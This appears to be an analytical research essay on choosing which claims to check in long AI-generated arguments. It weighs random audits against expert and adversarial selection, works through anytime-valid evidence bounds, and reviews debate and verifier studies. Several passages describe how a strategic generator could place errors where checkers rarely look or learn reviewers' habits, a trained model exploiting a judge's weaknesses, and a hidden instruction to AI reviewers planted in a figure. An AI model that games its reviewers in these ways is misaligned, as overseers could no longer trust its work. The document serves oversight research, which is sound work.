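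Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same issue in 2026 without training a model. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and favoured the ones a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain. The main analysis covered only 28 questions from three domains, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

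In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics were no better than no critic. This may be because a generator has time during a long training run to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas choosing among 50 existing solutions gives it much less opportunity to do so.

In both studies, the critic decided which flaw to raise, and the judge could read the solution but had no reliable way to look up whether a step was correct. Neither study included a judge that received randomly chosen steps to check. The generator adapted to the judge and, in training, to the critic as well, but it was never given a selection rule to evade. Kenton and colleagues also told the model to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode this instruction because the model could win more easily by solving the problem correctly.

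### The comparison nobody has made

The studies differ in who chose which claims to check and in how hard the generator tried to get errors past the judge, but none compared its way of choosing claims with random selection.

| Study | Who chose | Random selection tested? | Generator's incentive or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional worlds | Judge | No | Told to defend a wrong answer |
| Elasky and colleagues | Critic | No | Defended its own best answer |
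| Carro and colleagues | Debaters | No | Assigned a true or false statement |
| Sedoc and colleagues | Verifier | No | Defended its own best answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verifier | No | Told to defend a wrong answer |
| Kenton and colleagues | Critic | No | Trained to win the judge's approval |
| Arcadia Alignment | Critic | No | Solutions selected for the judge's approval |

Two other kinds of experiment come closer to the missing comparison. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared rules for deciding which steps of a coding agent to verify. Checking only the steps where the agent was finishing its work (4% of the total) let the agent solve 76.6% of the tasks. Checks at regular intervals didn't bring the same benefit. But the agent had no reason to hide its errors from the checks.

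The other kind of experiment uses images. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues showed a judge only a few pixels of a picture, and compared pixels that debaters chose with pixels chosen at random. A later version divided each picture into 36 squares and showed the judge four. With random squares, the judge identified 60.6% of handwritten digits. When two opposing agents chose the squares and the judge learned from such debates, it identified 92.3%. When a single agent chose the squares, it identified 95.8%.

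The opponent mattered more when the judge had learned only from random squares and couldn't adapt. A single agent then became better at misleading the judge as its search grew stronger, while accuracy with two opposing agents stayed about the same. But debate did barely better than combining the judge's verdicts over many random selections, which together show far more of the picture than four squares. Because every square shows a real part of the picture, these experiments test whether an agent can pick informative evidence, not whether a check can expose a lie.

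No published experiment appears to have varied only who chooses which claims to check in a long argument, while keeping the number of reliable checks the same and giving the generator the selection rule before it places its errors. Zhang and colleagues propose a study with human reviewers that would compare one overall check with a series of smaller ones, and fixed evidence with evidence supplied on request. It would record which points reviewers question, but it wouldn't compare ways of choosing them.

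Such an experiment could be fairly small. For chain arguments with one false claim and ten checks, the lottery's catch rate is 5%. If an opponent's choice of claims to check raised that to 20%, about 75 false arguments per rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That would take at most 750 human checks per rule, plus checks on some true arguments to measure how often each rule leads to a wrongful rejection. It would be harder to train a generator to place its errors where each rule is least likely to catch them.

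## How well do people choose what to check?

In most of the experiments so far, an AI system decided which claim to question. Mathematicians make the same decision when they referee a long proof, largely from experience. Keith Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians check arguments. They followed the logic, tried out statements on examples, and read an argument differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians about reading published proofs. Some read line by line, while others broke a proof into parts and asked what each contributed. They also relied on colleagues who had already read the proof, which saves the most time but doesn't help with an AI manuscript that nobody has read.

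*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough Is Wrong* (2008), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, is a first-hand account of what makes a reader suspicious. One sign is that the method seems to prove something much stronger, and perhaps false. Others include a conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions, and techniques that seem too weak for the problem. A reader can use these signs to decide where to look. For example, if a theorem shows that certain methods cannot work, the step to check is the one where the new argument is supposed to depart from them. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Readers soon noticed that his argument seemed to apply equally to a related problem that computers can solve quickly, so something in it had to be wrong.

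### Testing the conclusion instead of the steps

Random selection tests one claim at a time, but an expert can sometimes test all of them at once by checking the conclusion. Suppose a 200-step derivation concludes that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n − 1)/2. For n = 1, the formula gives 0, but the right answer is 1. The reader now knows that the derivation contains an error (here, a wrong sign) without reading any of the steps.

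Suppose a reader can work out some special cases independently, and a false conclusion gives the wrong answer in a fraction f of them. Checking one of these cases at random then exposes the false conclusion with probability f, however long the argument is. Li and colleagues' lower limit on the number of checks doesn't apply, because in their model each check reveals whether only one claim is true. But this method requires cases with known answers, which contracts rarely have. A strategic generator can also run the obvious tests itself and choose a false conclusion that passes them.

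Experienced readers also find problems that no list of claims would include. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Sandra Grinschgl, who studies how people interact with technology, read a psychology paper on AI and confidence at work. Its vague account of data collection puzzled her, and when she looked more closely at a bar chart, she saw that the lengths of the bars didn't match their labels. The journal later retracted the paper because the author refused to share the data. In another case, Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, looked for hidden instructions to AI reviewers and found one in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. He found it because he had thought about how an author might cheat. Checking ten random claims from the same paper would almost certainly not have revealed it.

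### What mathematicians read in October 2026

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts gave mathematicians far more to read than they could check. About 45% of the papers came with machine-checkable proof code, according to a November count by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean. The share is lower when counted by problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of 372 problems had such code and that many of the papers run to over 100 pages. Even the list of abstracts is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

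Readers mostly started with their own fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his specialty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean. Infobae also reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age reports that a mathematician who tried to read the paper on a favourite problem told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight out.

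These are sensible ways for busy people to spend their time, but they don't select the papers most likely to be wrong. Readers who follow their interests go to famous problems, so a dull lemma in an unfashionable area may get no reader. Bad writing is a better warning sign, though it mainly shows that a paper is hard to check, and a strategic generator could present a false result in clear, well-referenced prose. Andrew Sutherland of MIT chose a more useful criterion. His concern was the results without Lean verification, which were more than half of the total. He expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

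The sign error was in that unverified part. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. Both could be right if an outside reader prompted the audit, but neither outlet explains why anyone checked that sign, so the case is weak evidence for either expert intuition or systematic checking.

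The way the error spread suggests checking claims that several results depend on. A referee who read only one of the two dependent papers could have verified all of that paper's own reasoning and still accepted a false result. Someone who knew that both papers relied on the same construction could have protected all three results by checking it once. Choosing manuscripts by lottery would have given that construction no special attention.

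Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that the model must verify its work fairly well, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. How much this shows depends on how many manuscripts people had read closely. If 20 of the 722 manuscripts contained a fatal error, and readers had carefully checked a tenth of the 722, chosen without regard to where the errors were, they could expect to find about two. So many errors could have remained undiscovered a few days after the release, especially outside the famous problems.

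Over a longer period, mathematicians also check results by using them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined how far others had confirmed ten earlier OpenAI proofs. Other researchers had reused the method of one proof, and a stronger theorem supported a second. For a third, independent work confirmed that a conjecture of Alain Connes was false, but nobody had reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family of counterexamples. For a fourth, later work addressed the cases of equality but did not verify the proof of the main inequality. Mathematicians had tested the parts they needed for their own work, so a false claim was most likely to go unnoticed in a part that nobody wanted to use.

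### What referees miss

In the First Proof project, mathematicians pose problems from their own research before publishing the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the first round was informal and no one graded the answers. Scientific American reported that when the organisers released the solutions, experts almost immediately began to question AI proofs that had looked credible, and that full vetting was expected to take days. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

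According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), four AI systems produced 39 submissions in the second round, and at least two specialists reported on each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The third round, in October 2026, took into account the work that an incorrect proof creates for its readers. This work matters to a checker with a fixed budget, because time spent understanding a bad proof leaves less time for the others.

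*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second-round reports into a test for AI proof checkers. It left out one system whose proofs had many errors, along with every solution on which the referees disagreed. Referees often reported the same errors, and merging the duplicates left 24 distinct errors across 16 proofs, an average of 1.5 per proof. These arguments are therefore closer to a chain with one false claim than to one with twenty.

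Two referees can report mostly the same errors and still miss many others. Suppose each reports six errors and four are the same, so together they have reported eight. The second referee found four of the first one's six, or two thirds. If the referees read independently and each error is equally easy to find, the second referee's six errors should be about two thirds of the total. The total would then be about nine, and only one error should remain. But if both referees skip the same routine calculation, it could contain ten more errors and their overlap would be the same.

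Later reviews have found many errors that human readers had missed. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, peer-reviewed problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, ran an AI-assisted review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a further human review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained an error (*Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 2026). *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83.2%.

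In each case, people could recognise errors that earlier reviewers had missed. The weakness was at least partly in choosing what to check, although limited time and uneven effort must also have contributed. *To Err Is Human* measures how many of the mistakes GPT-5 flagged are real, but not how many errors it missed. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) partly addresses this gap for AI-written proofs. Two experts reviewed all 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong, and a random sample from one of its other categories. They confirmed 26 of the 29. In the other three, the AI judge had compared the proof with a longer published one and objected that it left out a case, but the statement didn't require that case.

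Referees can also be too easily satisfied by work that looks technical. *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes how the journal *Physics Letters B* published an article based on an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim read it and took a while to realise it was nonsense. He worries about papers that get through peer review because they look technically correct. Training a generator to satisfy reviewers would reward it for producing work that looks this way.

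### Habits that others can foresee

People who try to choose without a pattern usually follow one anyway. Financial auditors sometimes take *haphazard* samples, picking entries by hand without a fixed method. Under International Standard on Auditing 530, they should avoid conscious bias and predictability, such as always choosing or always avoiding the first or last entries on a page, and they can't use this method for statistical sampling. In *Haphazard Sampling*, Hall, Higson and colleagues (2012) studied hand-picked samples from accounting lists. They found that properties of the lists biased the selection, so the samples were not a good substitute for random ones.

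Even a slight habit can remove the guarantee. Suppose the chain example fills ten pages with 20 claims each, and the checker never picks the first or last claim on a page. Twenty claims then have no chance of being checked. Even if the checker's ten picks feel arbitrary, a generator that knows the habit can put its error in one of those twenty claims and avoid detection every time.

Ordinary AI users have even more predictable habits. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Some may have known the answer or looked elsewhere, but most would probably not have caught a false statement with a real link beside it.

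Other studies suggest what makes people check less. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on their own accounts, so it can't show that confidence caused the difference. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

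Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with its model Claude. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a program or a document, users were less likely to question its reasoning or check its facts, though only by a few percentage points. They may also have tested the program after the conversation ended. Still, these results suggest that a strategic generator could hide an error by putting it in a polished document, explaining it fluently and removing any contradictions.

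### Inspectors in Gujarat

The best-known field evidence for human discretion comes from pollution control. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, which normally decided which factories to inspect. In the experiment, the regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of factories, but it had to assign the extra visits at random.

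Plants that received the extra visits complied with pollution standards only slightly more often than the others. In an earlier, 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find plants emitting at least five times the limit, or to impose costly penalties.

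Duflo and colleagues modeled how plants and the regulator respond to each other, using records of about 10,000 interactions. In the 2014 version, they estimate that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. In the published version, they estimate that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This last estimate depends on the model because the experiment only added random visits to the regulator's own.

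The inspectors evidently knew something about which factories were the worst. They chose better than a lottery did, just as officials in the Senegalese tax audits chose better than a scoring formula. But part of the inspectors' advantage doesn't carry over to a long argument. The random inspections in Gujarat did find violations, since citations more than doubled, but they did little good because the regulator reserved serious penalties for extreme cases. In the chain example, any false claim is enough for rejection, so every false claim is an extreme case.

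A factory also has less freedom than an AI system, which can move an error from claim 58 to claim 131 by rewriting a few paragraphs. The factory can't move its emissions to whichever chimney the inspectors ignore, and pollution at five times the limit may be hard to hide from neighbours or from officials who know its equipment. To look clean, it would have to spend money on cleaner production, which is what the regulator wants.

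### When experience outweighs unpredictability

If the aim is to catch as many errors as possible on average, experience can be better than a lottery even when many generators are strategic. Let h be the chance that an expert finds an honest error, s the chance that the expert finds one placed to avoid the expert's habits, and q the share of false arguments that come from strategic generators. The expert catches more errors than the lottery when

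(1 − q)h + qs > k/n.

Suppose an expert with ten checks finds the error in an honest chain argument 30% of the time but never finds a strategic error. The lottery finds either kind 5% of the time. The expert does better on average if fewer than five in six false arguments are strategic. A journal whose authors mostly make honest mistakes should therefore trust its referees' judgement. Someone who needs a guarantee for one particular argument can't rely on this average, because the expert's soundness limit is 1.

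If a generator can predict which claims an expert tends to check, the expert can do better than random selection only if the false claim differs from true ones in some way the generator can't disguise. Choosing claims only by their position or type amounts to random selection with unequal odds, which gives no better guarantee than equal odds in the chain example.

Local knowledge can give the checker an advantage over the generator. Suppose a contract states that a warehouse has a loading dock, but the buyer visited the building last week and saw none. The buyer will notice the error however confidently the generator words the statement, and the generator can't entirely avoid this risk because it doesn't know what the buyer has seen. Mathematicians have a similar advantage when they compare a theorem with an unpublished example of their own. The advantage is greatest when the knowledge is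 private and bears directly on whether the claim is true. A general sense that experts tend to worry about long calculations helps less, because it is not private and doesn't bear directly on whether a particular claim is true.

A generator that has learned from many past reviews can exploit reviewers' general sense of what to check. Suppose the reviews are independent and the generator has data on which claims reviewers checked. If nobody checked a certain kind of claim in 59 reviews, the generator can infer with 95% confidence that reviewers check it less than 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. After 300 such reviews, that bound falls to 1%. If a lottery with known odds picks the claims instead, past reviews give the generator no further useful information.

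Records of past reviews are becoming easier to find. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the First Proof project released its referees' reasons along with the AI submissions. This lets other mathematicians examine the verdicts, but a developer could also train a model on the reports, and the model might learn which gaps referees notice. A model could learn this without the reports if it were rewarded each time a reviewer accepted its argument. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained was not told the judge's weaknesses, yet most of its solutions soon contained text that exploited them.

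Reviewers can use the same records to find out which kinds of claim they have never checked. But if they then adopt a new checking habit, the generator can learn that one too.

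## How can one review mix random, targeted and adversarial checks and keep a guarantee?

A predictable expert or a colluding opponent may never catch a strategic generator. Random checks have a known chance of catching it, though that chance is often small. Zhang and colleagues show how a checker can combine all three kinds of check in one review and still limit the chance of accepting a false conclusion.

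### Evidence that multiplies

The checker keeps a running number, the *evidence value*, which starts at 1. Before each check, the checker sets an upper bound q on the chance that the check would pass if the conclusion were false. If the check passes, the checker divides the evidence value by q. If it fails, the checker sets the value to zero and rejects the conclusion. The checker accepts the conclusion as soon as the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false conclusion, so the threshold is 20 for δ = 0.05. A pass doubles the evidence value when q is 0.5 but raises it by only about 0.5% when q is 0.995.

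If the bounds are right, then for every false conclusion and every strategy of the generator,

Pr[the evidence value ever reaches 1/δ] ≤ δ.

The proof treats the evidence value as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets everything on each check passing. If the conclusion is false, each check passes with probability at most q. A pass multiplies the money by 1/q and a failure loses it all, so on average the gambler has no more after a bet than before. The average therefore stays at or below one dollar, whatever rule the gambler uses for stopping. This means the gambler can reach 20 dollars at most one time in twenty, because reaching it more often and stopping there would bring the average above one dollar. This result is called Ville's inequality.

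Each bet only has to be fair given everything that has happened so far. The checker can therefore choose the next check based on earlier answers, and the generator can adapt its answers to earlier checks, without affecting the limit. The checker can also stop at any time, which ordinary statistical tests don't allow. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of "power posing" whose researchers tested people in batches and looked at the effect after each batch. With an ordinary test, each extra look raises the chance of finding a significant effect where none exists. With an evidence value, δ limits the chance of that error across all the looks combined.

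The guarantee covers one review of one unchanged argument. If a generator can revise a false argument and resubmit it after each rejection, a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it in each review can grow to 64% over 20 attempts. A checker who expects up to 20 attempts can raise the threshold from 20 to 400, which keeps the total chance at 5% or less.

### A coin toss before each check

The checker needs a value for q to use the theorem, but nobody can calculate how often suspicion will find a well-hidden error. Zhang and colleagues solve this with an *anchored mixture*. With a fixed probability λ, the next check is a *reference check*, which is random and has a known probability of catching an error. Otherwise, the checker can follow a suspicion, a risk score or an opponent's pointer.

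Let r be the chance that a reference check exposes a false conclusion when the checker carries it out correctly, and let c be the chance that the checker does so. In the worst case, the free checks never find anything and every mishandled check passes. A false conclusion then fails only if the reference check comes up, exposes the error and is one that the checker handles correctly. This happens with probability at least cλr, so

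q = 1 − cλr.

The checker has to follow the outcome of the toss. A checker who skips half of the random draws because they look dull has halved λ without adjusting q.

We set δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, and assume for now that the checker makes no mistakes. In the chain example, r is 1/200, so q = 0.9975 and each passed check raises the evidence value by 0.25%. In the redundant example, the sampling weights derived earlier give r = 1/4.88, so q is about 0.898 and each passed check raises the evidence value by about 11%.

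| | Chain example | Redundant example |
|---|---|---|
| Checks needed for certainty | 200 | 51 |
| Random draws only, δ = 0.05 | 598 | 14 |
| Half random, half free, δ = 0.05 | 1,197 | 28 |
| Half random, half free, c = 0.95 | 1,260 | 30 |

For the chain, the mixture gives no useful guarantee, because reading each claim once gives certainty with a sixth of the work. In the redundant example, certainty takes 51 checks, since claim A and any 50 sound papers are enough for the conclusion. The mixture needs just over half as many, but that is still well above the budget of ten. Ten passed checks would only limit the chance of accepting a false conclusion to 34%.

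Zhang and colleagues have the same problem with their conference schedule. For 100 requirements, λ = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the review needs 1,663 rounds. Making every check random reduces this to 332, which is still more than three times the number of requirements.

Drawing without repeats also shortens the mixed review, provided the checker makes no mistakes and also excludes the freely chosen claims from later draws. In the chain example, the half-random mixture then reaches the threshold only at the last claim. In the redundant example, a checker who verifies A first and then never repeats a paper needs 20 checks instead of 28.

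These calculations don't count the free checks, which can help a lot in practice. Suppose the checker makes ten half-random checks on the chain, and an opponent who knows the false claim directs the free ones. The checker then misses the error less than one time in a thousand, because the opponent almost always gets a turn. If the opponent is colluding with the generator, the checker still has a 2.5% chance of catching the error, compared with 5% for ten purely random checks. The mixture therefore halves an already weak guarantee in exchange for a much better result when the opponent is good.

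Splitting the checks in a fixed proportion between random and freely chosen ones works about as well as tossing a coin before each check. In the redundant example, 14 random draws keep the risk of accepting a false conclusion below 5% however many freely chosen checks the checker adds, because extra checks can't raise that risk. With the evidence value, the checker can also change plans midway. After 14 half-random checks that raised no suspicion, the checker could finish with seven random draws.

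*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers another way to use risk scores of unknown quality. An auditor draws transactions without repeats, with odds proportional to their recorded value, and estimates what share of the money is misstated. Scores from an AI system then help correct the estimate for chance variation in which transactions were drawn. If the scores follow the real errors closely, the estimate becomes precise sooner, and if they don't, their influence on the estimate fades. The stated confidence holds in both cases, whenever the auditor stops. Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated accounts. It is suited to estimating the total amount of error, but an estimate precise enough to reveal a single false claim in the chain would again require reading nearly everything.

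### Why a review can be too long

Longer reviews also reject more true conclusions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of accepting a true conclusion after n checks is at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is the chance that an honest generator answers a check adequately. An honest generator's errors therefore lower this limit as much as the checker's do. With a = 1 and c = 0.95, the 30 checks in the last row of the table guarantee only a 21% chance of accepting a true conclusion.

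The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a shortest workable review, and the limit on false rejection sets a longest one. For the redundant example, suppose the checker wants to accept at most 5% of false conclusions and at least 80% of true ones, and the honest generator makes no mistakes:

| Chance that the checker handles a check correctly | Shortest review, random draws only | Shortest review, half random | Longest review |
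|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 14 | 28 | 44 |
| 99% | 14 | 29 | 22 |
| 95% | 14 | 30 | 4 |

At 99% accuracy, a purely random review of 14 to 22 checks meets both targets, but no half-random review does. At 95% accuracy, neither kind meets them. If an opponent directs the free checks, c also has to hold for the true claims that the checker is most likely to misjudge.

The rule is fragile because one failure ends the review. Ramdas and colleagues warn against bets that can reduce the evidence value to zero, because no later evidence can raise it again. The checker could instead bet only part of the value on each check. With c = 0.95 and random draws only, a pass could multiply the value by 1.18 and a failure by 0.26. If the conclusion is true, the value would then reach the threshold after roughly 35 checks on average.

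A remedy that takes less work is to add a second reader. Suppose the checker rejects the argument only when the second reader, who is also right 95% of the time, confirms that a claim fails. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly fail a true claim in only one of every 400 checks on average. A random review then needs 15 checks and accepts a true conclusion at least 96% of the time, while a half-random review needs 31 checks and accepts a true conclusion at least 92% of the time.

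Better checks shorten the review itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices, X and Y, and claims that the product is Z. Comparing one randomly chosen entry of Z with the right value might catch a single error only once in 400 tries. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much stronger test in 1977:

1. Draw a random column t of zeros and ones.
2. Compute Yt, and multiply the result by X.
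3. Compute Zt and compare the two results.

If Z has a wrong entry, changing the matching digit of t from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results. At most one of the two settings can therefore make the results agree, so the test catches a wrong Z at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Like the encoded proofs discussed earlier, the test depends on algebraic structure that human judgement doesn't have.

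Zhang and colleagues then assume a fixed amount of effort for the whole review and estimate how reliably a person could carry out each test, with software doing the arithmetic. Their targets are at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance. Five tests meet both targets, with false acceptance at most 3.3% and true acceptance at least 91.1%. With four tests, the bound on false acceptance is 6.5%, and with six or more, the bound on true acceptance falls below 90%. Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact check, but they assume a person would do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be 6.2%.

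This comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. If direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would need only one check and would beat the five tests on true acceptance, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%. The example shows that dividing a review can help, but finding out when it does would require measurements of real people.

### How reliably can people judge one step?

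*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to measure this, an experiment on *factored evaluation*, in which each person judges one step of an argument without seeing the others. Staff at Ought, a research organisation, read film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, they wrote a claim, either true or false, and supported it with subclaims and short quotations. Another person added quotations against it. Participants then rated how likely each step was to be valid, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

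Given only the main claim, participants guessed correctly for 20 of 51 reviews, so they could not tell true from false without the argument. For 49 of the arguments, at least four people rated each step. One rule for combining these ratings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, but Ought picked that rule after seeing the data. Another reasonable rule rejected 12 true claims and accepted 9 false ones.

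The arguments had about four steps each, so rejecting half of the true claims corresponds to each step passing about 85% of the time. At that rate, a 14-check review would accept a true conclusion only about 10% of the time. The 85% figure probably understates how well people can judge a step, because mistakes by the people who wrote the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 wrongful rejections. In the notation above, it estimates ac, not c alone.

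Participants also tended to believe what they read. Their average rating for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false. In eight of the nine false arguments they accepted, they did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument's conclusion was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. Its subclaims were that the reviewer was excited about the film spreading, but none tied this to the film's politics. The opposing side could only offer quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is absent. A checker may therefore be less reliable on false claims than on true ones, and the rate of false acceptance depends on its accuracy on false claims.

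Dividing the work also helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls it an open question whether this holds in alignment research. For example, one subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is scheming, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the final conclusion.

There is now better evidence about AI judges from *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026), which compared models' verdicts with experts' on whether attempts to replicate research met a long list of criteria. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged 116 criteria in a single run, agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and extra computation didn't improve it. Splitting the criteria among separate runs raised agreement to 0.79. In one comparison,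 though, agreement was higher with groups of 32 criteria (0.86) than with single criteria (0.73). On 22 questions about clinical trials, splitting helped a weaker model but not the stronger ones.

Akinwande and colleagues also let an AI adversary write eight reports about the same work and submit the one the judge scored highest. On one submission, this raised the share of unmet criteria that the undivided judge accepted from 8% to 30%, while the divided judge stayed at 4%. Human attention may work differently, but a generator can choose the wording that makes an error hardest to see, so an estimate of c based on ordinary text may be too optimistic.

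An average can also mislead people into trusting a verifier in a field where its acceptance means little. When Sedoc and colleagues tested an AI verifier, 77% of the mathematics answers it accepted without revision were right, compared with 28% of the rest. In engineering, the figures were 31% and 56%, although there were only 25 questions.

The theorem also requires c to hold at every check, whatever happened at earlier ones. In the redundant example, about three of the 28 half-random checks are random draws of claim A. If the same checker does all three and misunderstands A, the repeats won't help. A 5% chance of such a lasting misunderstanding would use up the whole allowance for false acceptance, even if every other check were perfect. A different person should therefore judge A each time it comes up, preferably without knowing the earlier verdicts.

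In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), two trained graders gave the same score to 82% of 50 mathematics solutions, with no severe disagreements on the others. They scored whole solutions, so these results don't give a value of c for single steps.

More reliable verdicts take a lot of time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark 1,860 steps in AI solutions to olympiad-level problems, with the official solutions at hand. Reviewers then went over the verdicts three more times. This took over 500 hours in total, or at least 16 minutes per step. At that rate, the 28 checks in the redundant example would take about seven and a half hours, and checking all 200 claims in the chain would take about 54 hours.

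## Which parts of the choice cannot be written down as a procedure?

All the guarantees so far assume that someone has listed the claims and settled how they combine into a conclusion and what the terms mean. The rule that weights claims by damage also needs a damage figure for each possible error, and a checker who relies on a small sample needs to know that the argument is robust enough for a small sample to suffice.

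A step in choosing which claims to check can be hard to write down as a procedure for different reasons. There may be no rule that usefully limits the chance of error. A rule may exist but depend on information that only a person can give, such as what a buyer wants from a contract. Or an AI system may be able to follow the rule but, for now, do it worse than people. Better models could remove this last obstacle, but they couldn't supply a buyer's unstated wishes or overturn a proof that no rule works.

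### Claims that are not on the list

Random selection can't pick a claim that the generator left out. Suppose an AI system argues in 200 claims that a factory is worth its price. All 200 are true, but the argument doesn't mention that the factory's main customer has the right to cancel its contract after a sale. Suppose the same 200 claims are true of a second factory, whose main customer has no such right. Checking only the listed claims gives the same results for both factories, so a rule based on those checks accepts both arguments with the same probability. A rule that accepts the good purchase 95% of the time also accepts the bad one 95% of the time. In the earlier notation, ε_s is at least 1 − ε_c, whether the checker verifies ten claims or all 200.

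No method of choosing among the 200 claims can reveal what the argument left out, but a checker can start from a different list. Financial auditors routinely test in both directions. They check whether a recorded sale took place by picking an entry in the accounts and looking for the delivery note behind it. Sampling more entries would not reveal a debt the company left out, so to find one they start outside the accounts, for example with payments made after the end of the year, and look for matching entries.

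The factory's buyer can do the same. Suppose the company's files contain 40 agreements that the argument ought to cover, and it leaves out one. If the buyer picks ten of the 40 at random and checks whether the argument covers them, the chance of finding the gap is 25%. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the list now comes from the files instead of the generator. The guarantee covers only those 40 agreements, and someone still has to decide whether the files are the right place to look and whether anyone has removed anything from them.

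Software can catch unstated assumptions in some arguments. Lean, for example, rejects a proof step that relies on one. The code can declare the assumption as an extra axiom, but a reader can search for those. There is no such test for a contract or a research report. An opposing debater may point out an omission if it knows the missing fact. People reading alone often don't notice omissions, as Ought's experiment with film reviews showed.

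### True claims that don't support the conclusion

An argument can also be misleading when every claim in it is true. In physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, dishonest debaters broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who could only attack this breakdown seemed to do worse than those who built their own case. The researchers therefore changed the rules so that both sides presented their own case at the same time.

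The checker can add "these claims establish the conclusion" to the list as claim B, but checking B may be as hard as answering the original question. In the redundant example, the argument fails without B, just as it fails without A. B takes up only one check, and a checker who verifies A, B and eight different papers still catches a false conclusion at least 92% of the time. To check B, though, someone has to decide whether a majority of published papers is a good enough reason to accept the statistical assumption.

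If B is too hard for one check, two AI systems can debate it. A debate about whether an argument works, rather than whether its claims are true, is a *meta-debate*, which the rules of Barnes and colleagues allow. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims, and each may object to one of the other's claims or to the structure of the other's argument. The other debater then concedes or challenges the objection. A challenged objection can become the topic of the next round.

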